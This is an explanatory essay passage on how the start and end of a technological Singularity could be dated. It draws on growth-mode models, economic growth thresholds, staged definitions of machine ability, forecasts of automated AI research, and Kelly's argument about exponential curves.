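(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

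When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, the result is almost exactly the larger of the two terms, so the economy switches abruptly from one mode to the next. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

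| Growth mode | Doubling time (four terms) | Largest term from | Doubling time (three terms) | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Intermediate | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

If the Singularity is defined as a shift from one growth mode to another, the years of transition differ from those around them because the growth rate is steady before and after the transition but changes during it. Most other definitions give no such reason to set those years apart. The Singularity would start when growth first clearly departed from the old rate and end when it settled at the new one.

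But the models give very different dates for the last transition. They fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, yet one dates industry's takeover to 1903 and the other to 2020. Since two models that fit this well can differ by more than a century on the date of a past change, neither is a reliable way to date the next one.

### How much two jumps can support

By Hanson's figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry, if the economy's recent doubling time is taken as 15 years. Foresight Institute quotes his later conclusion that another jump of this size would make the world economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a longer range of three weeks to three months. Starting instead from 6.3 years, the three-term model's doubling time once industry has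 fully taken over, gives roughly the quoted range.

Hanson's estimates of the doubling time of the next growth mode have varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. In the 2000 revision, his preferred three-term model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the four-term model gave anything from about 18 days to four years. In the abstract of the final version, he claims only that history "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a separate model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and expected the change to fast growth in about a century and a half.

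The pattern is weak. Someone who knew only about the jump to farming, and expected the next one to be equally large, would have predicted that the industrial economy would double in under four years, but it takes about four times as long. The pattern does no better on timing. If industry had lasted for as much growth as foraging or farming did, the three-term model would have put the arrival of the next mode in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also refitted his models using only the data up to 1900. The four-term model then predicted twentieth-century growth closely (35-fold, against an actual 37-fold), but the three-term model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated industry's takeover forty years later than it does with the full data. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

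The jumps may also be getting smaller. Foresight Institute points out that the second was about a quarter the size of the first, and that a similar reduction would make the next one about 15-fold. The economy would then double every year instead of every few weeks. Two jumps are too few to show whether the factor is constant, shrinking or random. They may not even reflect separate modes, since Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history.

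Growth has at least become much faster more than once, so the steady growth of the past century is not guaranteed to continue. Tom Davidson similarly argues that people who distrust every detailed model of growth should still give some probability to another acceleration.

### Growth rates that would count as a Singularity

Several authors have proposed thresholds that don't depend on Hanson's pattern. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 per cent in a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

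To distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, the computer scientist Paul Christiano asked whether world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise any year in which output doubled would fall within a four-year interval in which it at least doubled. In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling comes first, which gives people some time to see the change and respond.

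If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so all these criteria can be compared as doubling times.

| Criterion | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's industrial mode at its recent speed | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Christiano's slower doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years |
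| Christiano's faster doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's next mode, if output doubles every month | about 4,100-fold | 1 month |

The thresholds of 20 and 30 per cent are far above anything the modern world economy has sustained, so ordinary booms won't reach them. But they are round numbers, and an economy growing at 30 per cent isn't different in kind from one growing at 25. They also mark only a start. If the period ended when growth fell back below 30 per cent, it would cover the whole era of fast growth rather than just the transition to it. That era might last for decades, and after twenty years the economy would be at least 190 times as large.

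Christiano's test can mark both the start and the end, although he didn't design it for that. The period could run from the beginning of the first four-year doubling to the end of the first one-year doubling. But in a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come first, so the period would have no start.

### The $44 trillion scenario

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. In the same lecture he announced that the Singularity had begun. According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), he conceded that the $44 trillion figure "sounds very outlandish". He had given a different forecast in an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, where he predicted growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year.

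Asianet Newsable (2026) gives current US output as $30.77 trillion. Reaching $44 trillion in four years would take growth of about 9 per cent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in just under eight years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives its 2030 figures at 2025 prices, so none of the predicted increase is due to inflation.

The number comes from the most extreme of three scenarios that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out for Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In this scenario, output at the start of 2030 is 40 per cent higher than in mid-2026, an average increase of 10 per cent a year. The increase has been described as almost 50 per cent, but that fits the model only if one counts from 2024.

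Growth in the scenario is fastest in the final year, which Korinek and colleagues put at 15.4 per cent, measured as a change in the natural logarithm of output. This means output rises by 16.6 per cent that year, a rate at which it would double every 4.5 years. That is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent and Davidson's of 30. Christiano's four-year doubling could be under way by then if growth kept rising. If the four years began in January 2029, output would have to grow by about 20 per cent in each of the last three, but the model stops in 2030. The thresholds also apply to the world economy, which would grow more slowly than the United States unless other countries grew as fast.

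By these criteria, even the extreme scenario contains no Singularity before 2030. It is also not a forecast. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. Growth reaches 5.4 per cent in their middle scenario, slightly faster than in the best year of the 1990s internet boom, and only 2.4 per cent in the mildest.

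### What could hold growth back

Whether AI can cause explosive growth depends largely on how easily its work can replace everything else the economy needs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use about 2 per cent more of it relative to the other. As an input gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if the elasticity is above 1, but shrinks if it is below 1, leaving the economy increasingly dependent on whatever is still expensive.

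Nordhaus made this his central question. In one of his simulations, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth changes slowly for decades, then rises very steeply after about 70 years, because information capital produces more information capital with less and less labour. With an elasticity below 1, the same improvements in computing would eventually make no difference to growth.

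He then derived six signs of an approaching Singularity and looked for them in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | The elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive | The share would reach 80 per cent around 2100 |
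| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has been falling slowly |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | It would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent |
| Statistics hide fast productivity growth | Negative | Industries that use computers show no broad acceleration |

The 80 per cent mark comes from Nordhaus's simulation, in which growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

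His tests are better at describing the present than at predicting how long the change will take, because extending past trends in a straight line can't rule out a later acceleration. He projected that capital's share of income would rise by about half a percentage point a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it rises from 40 to 55 per cent in three and a half years, or about four points a year. Productivity growth also rises, and capital grows faster than output, so the economy would pass three of his tests by 2030 after failing two of them for decades.

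Korinek and colleagues nevertheless assume strong bottlenecks. They divide the economy into tasks and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of all tasks, more than doubles productivity on them and does nine tenths of this work without a person. The remaining tasks limit the gain in total output. In a simplified version of their economy with a single input, if AI did a share *s* of the tasks at no cost, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)². Output would roughly double if AI did 30 per cent of tasks and quadruple if it did half. Either increase would be enormous, but it would happen only once. For growth to stay explosive, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks, including physical ones, which the model leaves out.

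Research has a similar bottleneck in the model. AI can do more of the thinking, but experiments still need laboratories and people, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call such effects a likely lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one reviewer also told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress. Because the model leaves out the loop that Good described, it can't be used as evidence that the loop won't happen.

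Davidson's argument for explosive growth relies on a different feedback loop. If AI lets machines replace workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". Suppose output is proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is the amount of capital. Growth is exponential if *α* is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if it is slightly more. If *α* is slightly less than 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

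This is a good objection to infinite output, but a weaker one to a period of growth above 30 per cent. If people invest a constant share of output and machines don't wear out, the growth rate is proportional to *K*^(*α*−1). With an *α* of 0.9, capital would have to increase tenfold before growth slowed by a fifth. Growth could therefore stay above Davidson's threshold for years while diminishing returns gradually slowed it.

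Most people surveyed do not expect such a dramatic change soon. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in each group was 2.5 per cent annual US growth, about half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts, even though the groups also expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance.

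### Late and incomplete figures

If growth passed one of the thresholds, statisticians would need time to find out. US agencies publish a first estimate of output about a month after each quarter and revise it for years, and a world total also has to wait for countries that publish their statistics more slowly. An annual rate of 30 per cent would be obvious despite the revisions, but the first departure from normal growth might not be.

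Ordinary fluctuations in growth make an early signal harder to recognise. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, US growth was unusually strong in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their scenarios is coming true, but that other economic shocks could hide the signs until closer to 2030.

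Measured output also leaves out things people don't pay for. If someone gets free legal advice from an AI system instead of hiring a lawyer, they may be better off, but measured output falls by the lawyer's fee. Korinek and colleagues don't count the value of AI used at home, most of which lies outside GDP. Paid goods are also hard to measure when they improve quickly, because statisticians have to decide how much of a new phone's price reflects better quality. Nordhaus agreed that official figures underestimate growth in several industries, but he doubted that this hid a general acceleration, because better computers should also have raised measured productivity in the industries that use them.

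Christiano's test also adds a delay, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over. The start date may also look wrong in hindsight. If growth were 10, 16, 23 and 30 per cent in successive years, output would slightly more than double, and the period would have begun in a year when growth was well below every threshold.

Hanson suggested detecting a new growth mode before it affects total economic growth, by looking for something small that already grows at the new rate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Someone who noticed this in 1800 might have guessed how fast an industrial economy would grow. But many things grow faster than the economy, and Hanson acknowledged that nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size limits them. AI computing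 capacity now doubles in less than a year, but only a later rise in total economic growth could show that this was the start of a new mode.

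## Can stages of machine ability mark the start and the end?

A rise in economic growth might come years after the change in machines that caused it. Several writers have tried to date the change more directly, using one level of machine ability to mark the start and a much higher one to mark the end. This supplies the second threshold that Kurzweil's forecast lacked. But ability is harder to measure than output or computing speed, so people may disagree about when a machine has reached a given level.

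### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers set out three stages in an article first published in 2010. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
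3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these limits to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. If the transition period runs from AI to AI++, it could therefore last a few years or most of a century. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

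He gave two arguments for the first premise, neither of which includes a year. The first is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how developers reach human level. If they use a method that is easy to improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should soon follow. Brain emulation is harder to improve, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected emulated brains to help researchers find another method, but the gap between AI and AI+ could then be long.

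The third premise is Good's argument, and it requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase. This takes 49 generations, or about 25 years at six months per generation and about four years at one month. The thesis alone therefore doesn't determine how long the transition takes.

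The thesis might also be false. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle to the loop itself. But he doubted they would stop it, because even among people, small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what they design.

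All of his premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. War could destroy the necessary industry, or energy or money could run short. People or machines might also decide not to build a successor, or stop others from building one. He thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. If a defeater arose after human-level AI arrived, the transition would have started but might never finish.

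### When machines drive their own improvement

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to a radically superintelligent machine. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, describes two points in between. At "crossover", the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation.

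Bostrom modelled the process with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn effort into improvement. After crossover, most of the effort comes from the machine instead of people, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If that effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster when recalcitrance falls.

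Crossover is a better starting point than human level because it marks a change in what causes progress, but it is hard to locate. In the guide's example, if Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the product contributes slightly to its own improvement. In a simple model in the guide, a project starts at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and gets help from it. It reaches crossover only when it is as large as the rest of the world. One commenter on the guide objected that Bostrom had given no quantitative idea of where crossover lies.

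Crossover might also happen more than once. Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract much more interest and investment. If companies responded by hiring many more researchers, the machine's share of the effort could fall back below half. A usable criterion would have to require that share to stay above half for some time.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described a threshold that depends on returns instead of shares. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads on average to *k* new ones. The reaction dies away if *k* is less than 1 and sustains itself if *k* is more than 1. When Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. For AI, the equivalent of *k* is how much further self-improvement a system gets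 from the improvements it has already made.

A return of 1 is a natural threshold, but it would be too low to mark the start of a Singularity. Yudkowsky noted that the world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, which already implies a return slightly above 1. The start would need a return well above 1, with little delay between rounds, and someone would have to choose how far above. The return would also be hard to calculate. Fermi understood uranium well enough to work out that his reactor would start between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands intelligence that well. Yudkowsky thought people probably can't know the date of an intelligence explosion in advance.

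### How long the change may take

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. These categories are too rough to date a takeoff. They leave out one that takes three weeks, for example, and they can be applied only after someone has decided when the takeoff began and ended.

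In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the Singularity as a radical and unprecedented break in human history, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. By his definition, it begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than people, and the change lasts "at most, perhaps a decade".

The limit helps separate the Singularity from the long history of technical progress, but it also settles some questions by definition. If machines took thirty years to go from slightly to vastly more intelligent than people, Bostrom would call it a slow takeoff, while Wood would have to say no Singularity had happened. The phrase "perhaps a decade" also leaves it unclear whether a twelve-year change would count. Wood names no condition that would show the change was over, so nobody could check whether it had stayed within the limit.

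Wood also declines to give a date. He argues that a single breakthrough in software can lead to far more progress than anyone expected, as neural networks did around 2012. Machines might need one new idea or a dozen to acquire common sense. He would rather estimate the probability that the Singularity will have arrived by a given year. His definition therefore limits the length of the period without dating it.

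### From 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks

Another way to define stages is to measure how much work machines can take over. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, sets the start at the point when AI can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and the end at 100 per cent. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes the thinking part of a plumber's work.

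"Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The criterion therefore doesn't depend on how quickly businesses actually adopt the technology. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so Davidson equates the 20 per cent mark with AI that could add about $10 trillion a year.

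He estimated the length of the interval from how much better AI has to get and how fast it improves. He measured both in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI system with the quality of its software:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much was plausible. If effective compute grows about 3.2-fold each year, it grows tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

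Davidson then replaced this simple calculation with an economic model. In the model, research spending brings diminishing returns, and AI speeds up research on software and chips as it takes over more of the work.

| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | about 5 |
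| Median of simulations that vary the assumptions | about 3 |

In the simulations, the interval had a 10 per cent chance of being shorter than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of being longer than 12.5. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened this range to between 0.3 and 20 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the documentation for a development version of the model, gives medians of 3.6 years for the interval and 2045 for its end, compared with Davidson's own median of 2043 for the end. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the end of the interval, so by his criteria the transition period ends before machines far surpass people.

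He called the choice of 20 per cent "fairly arbitrary". A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to pass 5 per cent, while at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. If each tenfold increase in effective compute automated an equal share of the remaining tasks, starting the period at 50 per cent instead of 20 would shorten it from eight years to five in the simple calculation.

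Davidson also acknowledged that the share of tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure. Nobody has a complete list of the world's cognitive tasks, and AI will create new ones. Weighting tasks by their value in 2020 keeps the criterion fixed, but the criterion becomes less relevant as people stop doing some of those tasks. The endpoint is especially sensitive to which tasks are counted, because a few unusual ones could remain unautomated for decades after AI had taken over nearly all the others.

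### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on the work of AI companies because that work drives the loop Good described. It divides the process into five milestones.

| Milestone | Main test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all the human coders at a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can fully automate AI research, with judgement equal to that of the best human researcher |
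| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Judgement here means "research taste", or skill in choosing what to investigate, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI Futures Project separates it from coding because faster coding helps only until a company runs out of computing power for its experiments, after which the company has to choose better ones.

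In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave mid-2032 as his median date for the automated coder, with a 10 per cent chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it arrives after 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the same model gave a date around 2029. Lifland thought superintelligence had a 30 per cent chance of following the automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three years. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that the transition takes more than three years or never finishes.

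These durations depend on whether progress speeds up once machines do all the research. Under Lifland's median assumptions, if better judgement is the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. Some simulated takeoffs last only months, while others stall until companies can obtain more computing power.

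The start date is just as uncertain. AI Futures Project estimates it by extrapolating from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR, which measures time horizons, considers the concept too poorly defined for this purpose. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one assumption, how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032. Because the model treats coding and research judgement as one skill, METR uses it to forecast when automation arrives but not how long the later takeoff lasts.

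Between April and December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its model's date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it corrected the model, not because of new evidence. It also changed its main milestone. The earlier one, the "superhuman coder", had to match a project with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best and working 30 times as fast. The new one, the "automated coder", only has to replace the existing staff. Forecasts made before and after the change may therefore refer to different events.

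### A faster pace of research

AI developers use similar thresholds in their safety policies to decide when they need stronger precautions. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two. The lower was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher was, in effect, a doubling of the pace of progress, with the effective compute used to train the world's best model growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024.

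Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the highest threshold for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also reach the threshold, even before anyone had observed this speedup.

The pace of progress is easier to observe than intelligence, and both companies chose a past period for comparison. But progress can also speed up without any help from AI. For example, a company that buys twice as many chips may train a much better model. To use Anthropic's threshold as the start of the Singularity, someone would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI assistance.

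Employees' impressions are a poor basis for that estimate. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic researchers reported that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but it also cites a METR experiment in which people systematically overestimated how much AI had helped them. Even a real doubling of productivity may not double the pace of progress if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

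A doubled pace might not last, either. The forecasters once assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. They later corrected this, because improvements get harder to find and the extra speed gradually yields less. Requiring the faster pace to continue for a year or several months excludes brief jumps, but an acceleration that lasts that long could still fade before any intelligence explosion. Neither company's threshold marks an end, since both were meant only to trigger precautions.

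### Who could tell that a machine had reached a level

Chalmers's 2010 article defines AI, AI+ and AI++, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, after hearing him present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define them. A judge would still have trouble applying the definitions. "Human level" means an average person in Chalmers's first stage and a human professional in Davidson's last one. AI Futures Project compares machines with a company's coding staff, then its best researcher, then the top experts in every field. A machine could reach these levels years apart, and any of those dates could reasonably count as the arrival of human-level AI.

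People may also improve with the help of machines. To keep the standard from rising, Chalmers fixes it at the ability of present-day humans, and AI Futures Project asks what a future AI could do if someone brought it back to the present. Both choices are sensible, but nobody will be able to carry out the comparison. By the time an automated coder exists, the company testing it may have no coders left who work without AI, and outsiders will probably have to rely on what the company reports.

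Levels above the best humans are even harder to judge. Chalmers admits that for any scale of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. So he requires a scale that matches people's intuitions well enough. But few people have clear intuitions about a mind as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse.

AI Futures Project offers a more exact rule, based on how ability varies among people. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median on a bell curve, a superintelligent researcher must be nine above it, a level that about one human researcher in nine billion billion would reach. The forecasters imagine drawing these researchers from parallel Earths. The rule works in a computer model, but in a real test there would be no such person to compare the machine with.

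### Whether the stages must come in order

The definitions settle some of the order. A superhuman AI researcher must also pass the test for an automated coder, so it can't come before one. The order of the later milestones is less certain. A machine might become a superintelligent AI researcher before or after it matches the top experts in law or medicine. AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

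Chalmers accepts that the loop need not begin at human level. A system with much less overall intelligence might still be able to improve itself, and would pass human level as it improved. He also restates his argument by replacing general intelligence with any ability that helps a machine create others with more of that ability, such as programming. Other abilities would then grow only as far as they are linked to it. If the links were weak, machines could become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at science or politics, and the loop could end without producing AI++.

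The interval between two stages might also be very short or disappear. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that a machine whose quality of thought finally matched a person's would be superintelligent at once, because it would already have other advantages, such as speed.

The period is supposed to capture an intelligence explosion, so the most awkward possibility is that AI begins to drive its own improvement before the period starts. Davidson thought AI research might be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If it is, AI will already have taken over most of that research by the time it can automate 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, which is where the period starts.

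## Can a smooth change have a start and an end?

All the criteria so far mark a point on a line that rises year after year. Some critics object that a smooth line has no natural place for such a mark, so any first or last year given for the Singularity just reflects how someone drew the chart. They are right about steady exponential growth, but their objection is weaker when the growth rate itself changes, as it did during the Industrial Revolution, which historians have spent more than a century trying to date.

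### Why the steep part is always close

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology and culture, made this objection in 2006 in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he reposted in 2026. He called the Singularity a mirage that moves along with the people watching it. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time and then shoots upwards. Kelly argued that this steep rise appears at the end of the chart, whatever date the chart ends on.

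The reason is simple algebra. A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *D* years follows

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Someone who begins the chart *s* years later sees

*x*(*t* + *s*) = 2^(*s*/*D*) × *x*(*t*)

Moving along an exponential curve has the same effect as multiplying the numbers on the vertical axis by a constant. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, a chart of 2026 to 2046 will look exactly like a chart of 2006 to 2026, with numbers about 33,000 times as large.

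The apparent bend therefore stays at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge. If the last value reaches the top of the chart, the curve is at 1% of the full height 6.6 doublings before the edge, and at 10% of it 3.3 doublings before the edge. With a doubling time of 16 months, a curve on a chart that ends in 2026 seems to start rising around 2017 and turn steep around 2022. On a chart that ends in 2046, those dates move to about 2037 and 2042. This may be why Kurzweil could see the "knee of the curve" around 2005 and again in the early 2020s. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same curve is a straight line with no knee.

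Kelly concluded that the Singularity is meaningless because it is always near, always now and always in the past. He added that if evolution counts as a kind of learning, intelligence has been improving itself since life began, with no break to mark as the Singularity.

His argument fits one of Kurzweil's own charts less well. The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The events form a straight line that stops about thirty years ago. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the Singularity seemed to be happening now. Kelly thought that someone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have found the Singularity happening then.

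In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic. Each equal step along the axis covers nine tenths of the time that remains, so the line can never reach the present. A straight line on this chart means that the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time left. That pattern is hyperbolic, not exponential, and it does point to a particular date. But whoever draws the chart chooses that date by counting the years back from the present. Most of the events are thousands or millions of years old, so counting back from 1800 instead would noticeably move only the last few points. Kelly was therefore largely right about the chart, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

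### Levels that matter

Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is "not a discrete event", but he argued that the level a quantity reaches still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 over three years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million machines to 80 million, which looks identical on a chart, but the effects on the world were profound.

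This is a good reply. The number of people in the world is the same however the chart is scaled, and a network of 10 million machines can reach a far larger share of them than a smaller one can. A level on the curve matters because of how it compares with something outside the curve, such as a population or a human brain.

Kurzweil's example is a reason to think the internet changed the world, but it still doesn't show when the change began. The network doubled about seven times as it grew from 80,000 machines to 10 million, and no single doubling turned it from a scientists' tool into a public one.

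### When the growth rate changes

Kelly's algebra works only while the doubling time stays the same. Multiplying a quantity by a constant doesn't change its percentage growth rate, so a change in that rate shows up whatever units the chart uses. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years until 2030 and every six months after that. On a logarithmic scale, the line becomes four times as steep in 2030, whether the chart is drawn in 2035 or 2060.

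The objection therefore defeats any definition that relies on the knee of a steady exponential, but not definitions that rely on a rise in the growth rate, such as a new growth mode in Hanson's sense or an intelligence explosion.

Kelly himself thought society was heading for a real change, a "phase shift" to a new level of organisation that people could not perceive until they had reached it. He compared it to the origin of language, and imagined a caveman announcing to his companions that they had begun to talk. Nobody could have made that announcement, because the first speakers acquired language too gradually to notice.

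After the 2026 repost, a reader told Kelly that his argument was about the rate of change, whereas a phase transition is a sudden change in the rules that happens while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when water boils. Kelly appears to have accepted the point in a reply, admitting that he had confused the two ideas and saying that a phase transition could come "any day now". If so, his claim that the Singularity never comes applies only to the vertical part of an exponential curve.

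### Altman's gentle Singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a smooth change with a definite start. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "past the event horizon". But he also wrote that progress is "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is Kelly's observation about exponentials.

Altman expected the change to be easy to live through. He wrote that 2025 had brought AI agents that could do real cognitive work, that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the physical world. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that the decade would probably be wildly different from any before it. He thought people would quickly take each wonder for granted and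 ask for the next one.

These two claims are compatible, because a takeoff can start without feeling dramatic. But if progress follows one smooth exponential, Altman had no more reason to place the event horizon before June 2025 than before June 2015.

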